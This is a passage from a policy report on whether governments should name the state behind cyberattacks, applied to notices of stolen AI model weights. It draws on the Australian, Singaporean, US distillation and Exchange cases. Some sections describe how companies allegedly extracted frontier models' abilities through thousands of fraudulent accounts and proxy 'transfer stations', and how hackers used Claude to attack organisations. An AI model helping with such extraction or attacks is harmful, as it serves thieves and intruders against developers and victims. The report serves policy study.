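Australia had a simpler reason to stay silent in 2019. In February it disclosed that hackers had breached its parliament's network, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison said that a foreign government was probably responsible but did not say which. Five people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, concluded in March that China's Ministry of State Security had carried out the attack (Packham, 2019, *ASD concludes China was behind parliament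 hack*). The hackers had also entered the networks of the three largest political parties.

Two of the five sources said that the agency's classified report, to which the foreign ministry contributed, recommended keeping the finding secret to avoid disrupting trade with China. China bought more than a third of Australia's exports, and one source said the authorities saw a "very real prospect of damaging the economy" if they accused China. Reuters had not seen the report, the government declined to comment and China denied involvement. Only anonymous accounts therefore support the trade motive, but it is consistent with Australia's dependence on Chinese buyers.

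Australia shared its findings with at least the United States and Britain, and Britain sent experts to help investigate. This let Australia get help from its allies, and let them check their own networks, without confronting China. Under a treaty that required it to tell every party, Australia could not have told only its allies. A state that depends on trade with the state it suspects would then have one more reason to claim it has no suspect.

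The name stayed secret for about six months. Sources gave it to Packham in September, even though the government had apparently told only a few close allies.

### When a victim does better by staying silent

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) sets out when it is rational for a victim to stay silent. It models the decision as a game between an attacker and a victim, called the blame game. The attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains *G* and the victim loses *L*. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

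Each player may be uncertain about the other. The attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, for example because it is in a weak diplomatic position or open to a counterattack. The victim is knowledgeable if it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. This requires the victim to understand the attacker's political position as well as identify the attacker.

A vulnerable attacker loses *l* when the victim blames it. The victim's own payoffs, apart from the initial loss *L*, are as follows.

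| Victim | Blames a vulnerable attacker | Blames an attacker that is not vulnerable | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Gains *g* | Loses *c* | Loses *N* |
| Not knowledgeable | Gains *g* | Loses *C* | Loses *n* |

The gain *g* could be a stronger reputation or the benefit of a counterattack. Fruitless blame harms the victim by revealing weakness or inviting retaliation, and the harm is at least as great if the victim had little evidence (*C* ≥ *c*). Silence also harms the victim, mainly through public anger. This harm is at least as great for a knowledgeable victim (*N* ≥ *n*), since people ask why their government let a known attacker go unpunished.

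A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, because it gains by doing so and loses by staying silent. If the attacker is not vulnerable, the victim should stay silent whenever the harm from futile blame (*c*) exceeds the harm from public anger (*N*).

A victim that is not knowledgeable has to guess. Let *v* be the probability it assigns to the attacker being vulnerable. Blame has an expected payoff of *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, while silence has a payoff of −*n*. Blame is therefore better when

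*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 6, *g* is 4 and *n* is 1. The victim should then blame the attacker only if it thinks the chance of vulnerability is above 50%. If public pressure raises *n* to 3, the threshold falls to 30%.

An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, but a vulnerable one that expects blame attacks only when *G* exceeds *l*. Better attribution alone therefore rarely deters anyone. The victim has to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses when blamed.

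Edwards and colleagues mention the OPM theft as an example of American restraint but do not analyze it. Their condition for tolerating an attack closely matches the official's explanation, since the administration judged that an accusation would do little to China and might deprive the United States of intelligence. They contrast such restraint with the accusation against Russia over the Democratic National Committee hack in 2016. They argue that public pressure in that case raised *N* until Washington spoke out, although Obama doubted that shaming would work on Russia. Australia also fits the condition, because trade made *c* large and voters, who did not know about the government's finding, could hardly be angry that it was being ignored.

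The fit is somewhat too easy, because nobody has measured these values and almost any silence can be explained afterwards by assuming that *c* was larger than *N*. Edwards and colleagues accept that policymakers would struggle to estimate them. China's vulnerability is also debatable. Beijing sent a senior official to head off sanctions only weeks after Washington decided to stay silent about OPM, which suggests that China had something to lose. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that the fall in Chinese commercial espionage might reflect vulnerability to exposure.

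If China was vulnerable, the model predicts that a knowledgeable United States would have blamed it. The prediction fails because, in the model, blaming an attacker hurts the victim only when the attacker is not vulnerable, but exposing an intelligence source hurts the victim either way. Adding a loss *s* for exposed sources would fix this. A knowledgeable victim would then blame a vulnerable attacker only if *s* were less than *g* + *N*, and US silence over the OPM theft could be rational even if an accusation would have hurt China.

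The model also treats blame as all or nothing, so it can't represent Clapper's "leading suspect", a private message to Beijing or Australia's disclosure to its allies. It covers a single round, counting future consequences among the losses from blame, and excludes cases where a victim knowingly accuses an innocent state.

For a weight breach notice, the model's most important omission is third countries. It has only two players, so a warning that helps a third country adds nothing to the victim's payoff. This mattered little with OPM because the files mainly concerned Americans. After a theft of weights, other countries may be the next targets, and a notifying state that considers only its own interests will name the suspect less often than those countries would like.

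A treaty duty to name the suspect would raise *N*, because silence would become a breach. It might also lower *c*, because the notifying state could tell the suspected state that the treaty had left it no choice. It would not lower *s*. A government that claimed to have no suspect, and was believed, would face only the smaller penalty *n*.

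## Singapore's disclosure of UNC3886, 2025

In July 2025 Singapore named the hacking group attacking its critical infrastructure, but not the state the group might be working for. A notice of stolen weights could do the same, giving other countries a name to look up without accusing a government. This seems a sensible compromise between naming the suspected state and naming no one.

### What the minister said

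K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, disclosed the attack on 18 July at a dinner for the tenth anniversary of the Cyber Security Agency. He said that a group called UNC3886 "is attacking our Critical Infrastructure, right now" and could use its access for espionage or major disruption (official transcript, *Opening Speech by Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not say which companies it had attacked or how it got in, because he thought further disclosure would harm Singapore's security.

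He also stopped short of saying that a state was behind this attack. His speech says that advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled hackers who stay inside a network for a long time, "typically act on State objectives", and gives UNC3886 as an example. The Star's *Critical infrastructure in Singapore under attack by cyber espionage group* (2025) called the group "state-sponsored", which is a fair inference from the speech but not something he said.

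Shanmugam was more direct about state involvement in older incidents. He said that attackers "likely linked to a foreign Government" had broken into the foreign ministry in 2014 and stolen the records of more than 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a healthcare provider, in 2018. He did not name a group in either case. After the SingHealth theft, officials had said that naming the perpetrator was not in the country's interest, according to Inquirer's *Singapore says it won't name hackers who targeted PM* (2019).

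*Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident* (2025) records reporters questioning Shanmugam the next day. He said the government had named the group because it had "confidence as to who the attacker was" and thought Singaporeans ought to know where the attack was coming from. One reporter noted that the security firm Mandiant had linked UNC3886 to China, and asked whether Singapore feared retaliation. Shanmugam called that speculative. He said the group's links were "not something I want to go into", and gave no reason. The Week's *Singapore asks operators to immediately report suspected cyberattacks* (2025) reported that he again declined to name a country two weeks later.

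Others have suggested reasons why Singapore did not name a state. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, argues that publicly identifying another country as a threat could fuel xenophobia in Singapore, which has many naturalised citizens and foreign residents. RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists risks similar to those that worried US officials after the OPM theft, such as counter-accusations and exposed intelligence sources. These reasons are plausible, but Singapore's government has not confirmed any of them.

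### From the group's name to China

Anyone who looked up UNC3886 would soon have found reports of a suspected link to China. Google-owned Mandiant first detected the group in 2022, according to The Business Times' *What is UNC3886, the group that attacked Singapore's telco infrastructure?*. Mandiant describes it as a "suspected China-nexus espionage actor", and CNA's *Singapore telcos targets of UNC3886 cyberattack* quoted that phrase alongside the official account. Techgoondu's *Facing attack on critical infrastructure, Singapore calls out hackers this time* (2025) argued that by naming the group, Shanmugam had made it clear who was responsible.

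An annex to the speech explains that "UNC" is Mandiant's label for an uncategorised group, which its analysts recognise by its consistent use of the same hacking techniques. UNC3886 is a pattern of activity that analysts believe has a single author. The label does not specify whether the people behind it are intelligence officers or contractors, and they could be either. Security firms also define groups differently. Sygnia, for example, tracks a group it calls Fire Ant, whose tools and targets overlap with those of UNC3886, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked UNC3886 Targets Singapore Telecom Sector in Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026).

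A notice that gave only a group's name would therefore leave part of the attribution to private companies. It could also make the link to a state seem more certain than it is. Singapore was confident that the attacker was UNC3886, but Mandiant only suspects that the group is linked to China, and a hurried reader may apply Singapore's confidence to both judgments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a notifying state is 95% sure which group stole some weights, and that analysts are 80% sure which government the group serves. The chance that both judgments are right is 76% (0.95 × 0.8). The notifying state would have to give the 76% figure if it named the government, but if it named only the group, it would give 95% and readers would have to work out the lower figure themselves.

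### The embassy's protests

The Chinese embassy objected within a day, although Shanmugam had not mentioned China. In a Facebook post, it dismissed the claims of a Chinese link as "groundless smears and accusations" (Malay Mail, 2025). It complained about local media that had cited "so-called information from a certain country's cybersecurity company" (The Week, *Singapore fighting alleged China-linked cyberattack in whole-of-government approach*, 2025). Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, identified the outlets as The Straits Times, Lianhe Zaobao and Channel NewsAsia.

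In an August letter, *China firmly against and cracks down on all forms of cyber attacks* (The Straits Times, 2025), the embassy also complained that a commentary on the disclosure had relied mainly on Mandiant and on accusations by American officials. In February 2026 Singapore published more about the attack, again without naming a country, and the embassy again protested against "certain media outlets". According to Stomp's *Chinese Embassy in S'pore expresses 'strong dissatisfaction' over reports*, the embassy added that hackers had targeted China for years.

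Not naming the state did not prevent a dispute, but it may have kept the two governments from arguing with each other. The reported protests were directed at journalists and an American company, so Singapore's ministers did not have to defend or withdraw an accusation, though Beijing may also have complained privately. China reacted far more harshly to the 2014 US indictment, but an indictment is a more hostile act than a minister's speech, and China has warmer relations with Singapore than with the United States. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference came from omitting China's name.

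A confidential notice of a weight breach would offer less of this protection. The embassy could blame the press because the press had made the connection publicly. If only governments received the notice, the suspected state could blame only the government that sent it. The suspected state could still say nothing, on the grounds that nobody had accused it, and might welcome that excuse if it wanted to avoid a quarrel.

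### What Singapore disclosed in 2026

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave a fuller account on 9 February 2026 in *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's major telecoms operators, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The operators noticed the intruders first and alerted the authorities. In one case the group got past a firewall with a zero-day exploit, which uses a software flaw with no available fix. In another it installed rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

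The hackers stole a small amount of technical data, mostly about the networks. In one instance they gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. Investigators found no evidence that they had taken customer records. More than 100 defenders from six government agencies worked on the response for over eleven months. In June, *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026) described the affair as an "attempted cyber intrusion", a milder description than the agency gave in February, when it said the group had got in.

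The response began in March 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026). The authorities therefore worked on the intrusion for about four months before they named the group, and waited almost seven more before they identified the victims. They withheld the details to protect the ongoing operation.

A government reporting stolen weights could not withhold the technical details for as long, though it would face some of the same pressure to wait if the thief were still inside the developer's network. Singapore dealt with this by informing critical sectors and the public separately. According to the annex to Shanmugam's speech, the Cyber Security Agency was sharing threat intelligence so that critical sectors could take precautions. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore International Cyber Week* confirms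 that some of the information the government gave infrastructure owners was classified. When asked in parliament why the government had disclosed the attacks publicly, the digital development ministry answered that the public needed to know such threats were real (MDDI, 2026).

### What a group name gives defenders

Once defenders know a group's name, they can find what others have published about it, including its habits, its tools and its indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. The annex to Shanmugam's speech, for example, says that UNC3886 exploits unknown flaws in network devices from Fortinet, VMware and Juniper Networks, sometimes combining several flaws in one attack. It also says that the group hides in the software that runs virtual machines, where ordinary security products may not detect it. An engineer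 elsewhere who read this would know which equipment to check first.

But the catalogue covers only what someone has already seen and published. The Hacker News reports that Singapore did not disclose the details of the zero-day flaw, so knowing the group's name would not have helped another telecoms company fix it. Attackers also change their servers and rewrite their tools. If a weight breach notice listed the techniques and indicators from the theft itself, defenders could search for the intruder without knowing its name. The name would still help them connect the theft with older cases.

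### What it leaves out

In Singapore's case, the hackers stole network plans, which gave a clue to how they would use them. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said the data would probably help them "understand the terrain". Defenders could respond by changing their networks and watching for another break-in, whichever government was responsible. Naming the state would have added little to that advice.

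Stolen weights are much weaker evidence of the thief's plans, because the same model can write software, search for security flaws or answer customers' questions. The danger depends largely on who holds the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one server can run 50 copies at once. A gang with two servers could run 100 copies, whereas a government with 10,000 servers could run 500,000 and search for flaws in many countries' networks at once. The thief's intentions also matter, since a spy agency might keep the model for its own hackers or pass it to a domestic company.

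The recipients can't tell from a group's name which of these to prepare for. According to the annex, security firms believe UNC3886 is interested in geopolitical and economic espionage, and possibly disruption. That is useful, but it doesn't cover computing power or who else would get the file. The hackers who steal a model may not be the people who run it. If the recipients knew which state had the weights, they could estimate how many copies it could run. If that state was short of advanced chips, countries with large data centres could watch for attempts to rent capacity through intermediaries.

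The recipients might learn much of this anyway by working out the state from the group's name. But the easier that is, the less leaving the state out protects the notifying government from a quarrel. If a group is so obscure that nobody can connect it to a government, naming it will offend no one, but the recipients will learn almost nothing about where the weights have gone.

### Australia's unnamed "state-based" actor

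Australia did the opposite in June 2020, when it said a state was behind a series of attacks but did not name the hacking group. Prime Minister Scott Morrison, whose government had kept its finding about the parliament hack secret, announced that a sophisticated "state-based" actor was attacking Australian governments, companies and essential services. He declined to say which state, but added that few were capable of such an operation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the intruders' techniques and indicators of compromise, so defenders could start searching at once.

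Officials soon told Reuters anonymously that China was the chief suspect, and Beijing denied involvement. Relations were already deteriorating over Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, so China's later trade restrictions are hard to attribute to this statement. Still, not naming the state failed to keep China out of the news coverage, as it did for Singapore five years later.

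For stolen weights, the Australian wording would give recipients more information about the danger than a group name with no known sponsor. They would learn that the holder probably has substantial computing power and is unlikely to post the file online. The wording resembles a suggestion by Carnegie and SIIS, an American and a Chinese think tank, that governments could say "state-sponsored" without naming the state. But it puts every capable state under suspicion, and for a theft from a well-defended AI developer, the list of such states may be very short. An innocent government on that list might reasonably prefer that the notice name the real suspect.

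### A compromise only for some thefts

Naming only the group can work when the notifying state wants to help defenders and is content to let others draw the political conclusion. Singapore did this, and a year later it was still naming UNC3886 without naming a country. But when the group is this well known, the notice amounts to an accusation against a state everyone can identify, and its main advantage is that the notifying government doesn't have to defend it. That is useful to a small state, but recipients have to infer which state was responsible, the fact they most need to know after a theft of weights, with no official confirmation or stated level of confidence.

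Drafters would also have to decide whether a group name counts as naming a state. "UNC3886" would not satisfy the wording suggested earlier for a rule that requires the state's name, because it does not identify any state. A rule that excludes the state's name would, read literally, allow "UNC3886", so a government could accuse China without breaking the rule just by citing Mandiant's label.

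## The US advisory on AI distillation, 2026

In September 2026 three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. That was a weak claim about the state, but it named the state directly, whereas Singapore had named only a hacking group and left readers to identify the state. The companies had allegedly harvested the models' outputs. This is a smaller loss than a theft of weights, and no weights were taken, but the case is probably the closest any government has come to announcing that a rival's companies took frontier AI capabilities.

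### How distillation differs from weight theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company gains some of the stronger model's abilities, but it still needs a model of its own and the chips to train it. Someone who steals the weights has the original model and can run it immediately.

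A developer that notices distillation can close the accounts involved or give them worse answers, but neither step helps once weights have been stolen. The developer also has a record of what each account asked, whereas after a weight theft it may have little more than signs of a large transfer. Distillation should therefore be easier to trace, at least to an account.

Distillation is harder to condemn than the theft of weights. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but complain that the Chinese companies broke the developers' terms of use and evaded their geographic restrictions. Copying weights from a private server is a crime in most countries. A government can openly defend companies accused of distillation, but it would almost certainly have to deny a theft of weights.

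### From three laboratories to six companies

The American company Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026. It reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may not have looked unusual until Anthropic connected them.

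The White House was vaguer in a memo of 23 April. Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, blamed deliberate, industrial-scale distillation on foreign entities "principally based in China", according to an Associated Press report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). He named no companies (Even Keel News, 2026), although Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already named the three laboratories. President Trump was due in Beijing the following month, which may explain the vagueness, but no official has confirmed it.

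The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats around the world to tell other governments it was concerned that adversaries were distilling American models. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. This is the closest the case comes to a notice of stolen weights, because one government was warning others and naming companies. But the United States, like Australia in 2019, could choose which governments to tell. The cable also reached the press before Trump left for Beijing.

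Kratsios later accused Moonshot by name of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates the accusation to July, while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June. July is more likely, since that is when Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model it had supposedly trained on Fable's outputs.

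On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They listed twelve models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled and eighteen that Moonshot had. They also described what each company wanted from the models, such as coding skills or the step-by-step reasoning that developers usually hide from customers.

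The advisory is marked "TLP:CLEAR", which means recipients may share it without restriction. The label belongs to a common system for sharing security information, whose stricter labels limit a document to a particular community, an organisation or named individuals. A weight breach notice could use the same system to send the technical details widely and the suspected state's name to fewer readers, unless the treaty entitled every party to both.

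### Evidence against the companies

The agencies specified which models each company had used but gave much less detail about how they had identified the companies. Identification is difficult because American developers do not sell to customers in China, so the requests arrive through intermediaries. The advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that hide where a request came from. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that professors, students, software developers and hobbyists also pay for these services. A request through a transfer station might therefore come from Alibaba or from a student in Shanghai.

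Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the agencies told developers to look for. They include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs help a developer recognise distillation, but to identify the company behind it, investigators would need other evidence, such as payment records, an account that an employee had used carelessly or secret intelligence.

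Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, well after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have misdated part of the campaign. They also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI lets anyone download and run it. None of this clears either company, but a suspected state could use similar slips in a weight breach notice to discredit the rest of the notice.

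The advisory and the developers' reports may also share much of their evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the records of who queried their models, and both would benefit if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. The agencies' agreement with Anthropic does little to confirm its claims if the agencies relied mainly on those records, but does more if they had intelligence of their own.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

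The agencies mentioned the Chinese government's role briefly, writing in their summary that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and at the start of the attribution section "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They stated the distillation as fact, so "likely" qualifies only the government's knowledge. US intelligence agencies' drafting standard defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%. It treats confidence separately, and the agencies gave no confidence level here.

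The agencies offered no evidence in either passage that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, and they did not claim that it had directed the companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the agencies had claimed awareness, not direction. According to CyberScoop's summary, the agencies said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, because officials can know about something without wanting it to happen.

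The agencies' wording also leaves unclear what the officials supposedly knew. It could mean they knew only in general that Chinese companies distilled American models, which anyone could have learned from the news. The Chinese government had certainly heard that accusation by April 2026, when its embassy was publicly rejecting it. The wording could also mean the officials knew in 2024 that a particular company was using thousands of false accounts, which would be far more serious.

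Each possible claim about a government's role needs different evidence and has a different legal effect.

| Claim about the government | Evidence that would support it | Would the companies' conduct be the state's own? |
|---|---|---|
| It knew | Company reports to a ministry, or officials discussing the practice | No |
| It encouraged the practice | Speeches, targets or rewards for companies that did it | Generally not |
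| It paid for the practice | Contracts, grants or transfers | Not on funding alone, in the Dutch government's view |
| It directed the practice | Orders to carry out particular operations | Yes, under Article 8 |

A government's awareness still has some legal relevance. The UN experts' report of 2015 included a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The norm fits distillation badly, because a company that breaks another company's terms of use is not normally breaching international law. It would fit better if a government knew that hackers on its territory were breaking into foreign AI developers' systems and did nothing to stop them.

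The draft rules suggested earlier cover a state that "carried out, ordered or sponsored" a theft of weights. They would not cover a state that merely knew, so a government with evidence this thin would have no duty to name anyone. Drafters could extend the duty to states that knew, but many governments know something about the hackers in their territory, and the notice would then link a state to a theft while accusing it of very little. A more useful rule would have the notifying state choose the suspected state's role from a defined list and give a confidence level for that choice.

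A government that describes a state as "aware" in a notice should expect many people to read "responsible" if the notice becomes public. Defense One reported the hedge accurately in its article, but ran a headline that *China* is trying to steal the models' secrets. CyberScoop also wrote in its headline that the agencies had accused China of distillation, when they had accused six companies based there.

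### How Beijing replied

China rejected the accusations at every stage. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the specific reports but urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*.

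The commerce ministry gave the longest reply on 9 September, and National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates it in full. The ministry called the allegation baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards because American developers distil Chinese models, and of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests. It also objected to terms of use that exclude whole countries. The Chinese companies had allegedly broken such terms, among others.

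In this statement, the ministry defended the companies but did not address the claim that the Chinese government had known about the campaigns. The advisory's claim about the state was weak, so the ministry had no strong reason to say more. If the agencies had accused Beijing of ordering the campaigns, the ministry would presumably have had to deny it directly.

The ministry also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It apparently meant retaliation in general, not the legal remedy of the same name. In July, when American officials spoke of possible sanctions, it had similarly promised "all necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In both statements Beijing threatened to retaliate for restrictions on its companies but answered the accusation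 itself only with words.

In July the ministry had also argued that the American and Chinese models came out too close together for distillation to explain China's progress. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distilled data matters mainly in post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Moonshot could in principle have built most of Kimi K3 before Fable existed and used Fable's answers only at the end. Moonshot attributes the model's gains to changes to its architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

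### Sanctions and retaliation up to December

As of early December, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any of the six companies for distillation. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which would have restricted American exports to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Three months later it named DeepSeek in the advisory, which carried no penalty.

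Other measures followed in the autumn, for different reasons. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had stolen AI trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. None of them was among the six. A jury had convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge dismissed the espionage charges, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The trade-secret convictions, which require no such proof, stand, and the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing.

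A day later the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek's products from federal civilian computer systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *Sanctions Update* (2026), the order was based on the risk that government data would reach servers in China, not on distillation.

A wider rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the computing power that overseas data centres can provide to companies headquartered in China, whether or not they have distilled anything. The rule could delay the next flagship models of Z.AI and Moonshot, according to people familiar with the two companies cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A similar measure could also limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief could run. To apply it, a government would need to know which country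 the thief was based in, but not necessarily whether that country's government was involved.

According to the same report, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed both Chinese companies, and Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If the anonymous sources are right, the developers' safeguards hindered the two companies more in the short term than anything the US government did in response to the advisory.

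China's closest thing to retaliation came on 26 October, when its commerce ministry published draft rules against foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets. Under the rules, the ministry could bar such companies from investing or trading in China and keep their staff out of the country. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) for 2 November notes that the draft appeared exactly a week after the Ding sanctions. The timing suggests a connection, but ministries rarely write such rules in a week, and the draft concerns trade secrets in general and does not respond specifically to the distillation advisory.

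### The incident channel

On 25 September, 17 days after the advisory, the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States had publicly accused six of China's leading AI companies and suggested that their government knew, but this did not prevent the agreement. In 2014, by contrast, China suspended the two countries' cyber working group after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers.

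No one has shown that the advisory brought about the agreement. In its reply on 9 September, the commerce ministry said that the two presidents had already agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) noted the next day that talks between them were due later that month. The summit probably determined when they announced the channel. Both governments also had reasons unrelated to distillation for wanting it.

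The sequence also does not show that the channel would survive a notice naming China as a thief. The agencies accused companies of a practice that China considers lawful, whereas the 2014 indictment accused serving officers of crimes. A notice of stolen weights that named an intelligence service would be more like the indictment than the advisory, although sending it confidentially would spare China a public accusation. The channel was also new, so China did not have to decide whether to keep using a channel through which it had just been accused.

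### When the developer names a state first

AI companies can also accuse a state before any government does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with a few successes. It called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. This was a stronger claim about Beijing than the US agencies made ten months later, even though they could draw on intelligence services. But GTG-1002 was allegedly spying, while the six companies were allegedly improving their products.

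Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which left other organisations unable to search their own networks for the same hackers. Anthropic also did not explain publicly how it had connected the group to the Chinese state, so readers had to trust its judgment. Some suspected that the report was partly marketing, because it portrayed Claude as capable of doing most of the hacking. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold evidence back, such as protecting the victims or its methods of detection. Governments may have the same reasons, but a government that accuses another state at least risks a diplomatic quarrel, which gives it some reason to be careful.

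An AI developer has some unusually good evidence about hackers who use its model. It can see what they typed and when they worked, and it may have their account and payment details. This evidence can help identify the operators or distinguish one group from another, but it rarely shows who employs them. After a theft of weights, the developer would know its own network best but would probably still need a government's intelligence to link the thief to a state.

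A treaty on notices would bind governments, but a developer whose weights were stolen could still publish its own accusation unless domestic law prevented it. If the developer named a state first, leaving the name out of the notice, as a treaty might require, would do little to keep it secret, and recipients might infer from the omission that the government disagreed. A rule requiring the name would pressure the government to endorse the developer's conclusion or visibly depart from it, possibly before its own investigators had finished. The government should therefore state in the notice whether it reached its judgment independently or is passing on the developer's, since recipients might otherwise count the same evidence twice.

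## The joint attribution of the Microsoft Exchange hack, 2021

On 19 July 2021 the United States and many of its allies issued statements linking China to the mass hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers. A state giving notice of stolen weights might also want its allies' support, because a joint accusation is more credible. The Exchange case suggests that this support can take months to arrange and that some allies will use weaker language.

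### From the break-in to the accusation

Organisations use Microsoft Exchange to run their own email servers. Since January 2021, the security firm Volexity had been investigating intrusions through flaws in the software, according to Help Net Security's *Exchange Servers targeted via zero-day exploits, have yours been hit?*. On 2 March Microsoft (2021) released fixes for four zero-day flaws and attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group it called Hafnium. Microsoft judged the group to be "state-sponsored and operating out of China", based on its victims and methods. Hafnium worked mainly from rented servers in the United States, so a warning that gave only the servers' location would have pointed to the wrong country.

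| Date | Event | Days after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2021 | Microsoft releases the fixes and names Hafnium | 0 |
| 10 March | The FBI and CISA publish a joint advisory | 8 |
| End of March | 92% of customers have installed the fixes, by Microsoft's count | 29 |
| 28 June to 13 July | EU members probably discuss their declaration | 118 to 133 |
| 19 July | The allies publish their statements | 139 |

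The allies spent only part of the 139 days negotiating. *The 19th of July* (Soesanto, 2021), the most detailed study of the statements, infers the dates of the EU's discussions from the agendas of a working party on cyber issues. If Soesanto's dates are right, the EU took about three weeks from first discussion to publication. American investigators presumably spent part of the earlier period identifying the hackers, and the White House had to decide whether to accuse China, but neither has published a timeline.

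Most of Microsoft's customers had protected themselves long before any of these governments formally blamed China. They needed the fixes quickly, because within three days of announcing the flaws, Microsoft saw other hackers using them. After a theft of weights, other developers would need to know just as urgently how the thief got in, but the thief's identity would still matter after they had all protected themselves.

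### What each of them said

The White House (2021) blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible* also blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. The Council of the EU's *China* (2021) said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. NATO reported what some of its members had concluded.

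| Statement | Key words | What it claims about China | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "affiliated with PRC's MSS" | Hackers linked to an intelligence service did it | "High degree of confidence" |
| United Kingdom | "Chinese state-backed actors were responsible" | Hackers backed by the state did it | "Almost certain" |
| European Union | "undertaken from the territory of China" | The activity came from China | None |
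| NATO | "acknowledge national statements by Allies" | Canada, Britain and the United States have blamed China | None |

The EU's wording leaves open whether the Chinese government was involved in the hack. In its declaration, the EU asks China not to allow its territory to be used for malicious cyber activities, which would make sense even if the hackers were ordinary criminals. NATO's statement would remain true even if the three members that blamed China were wrong. NATO also offered China a "constructive dialogue".

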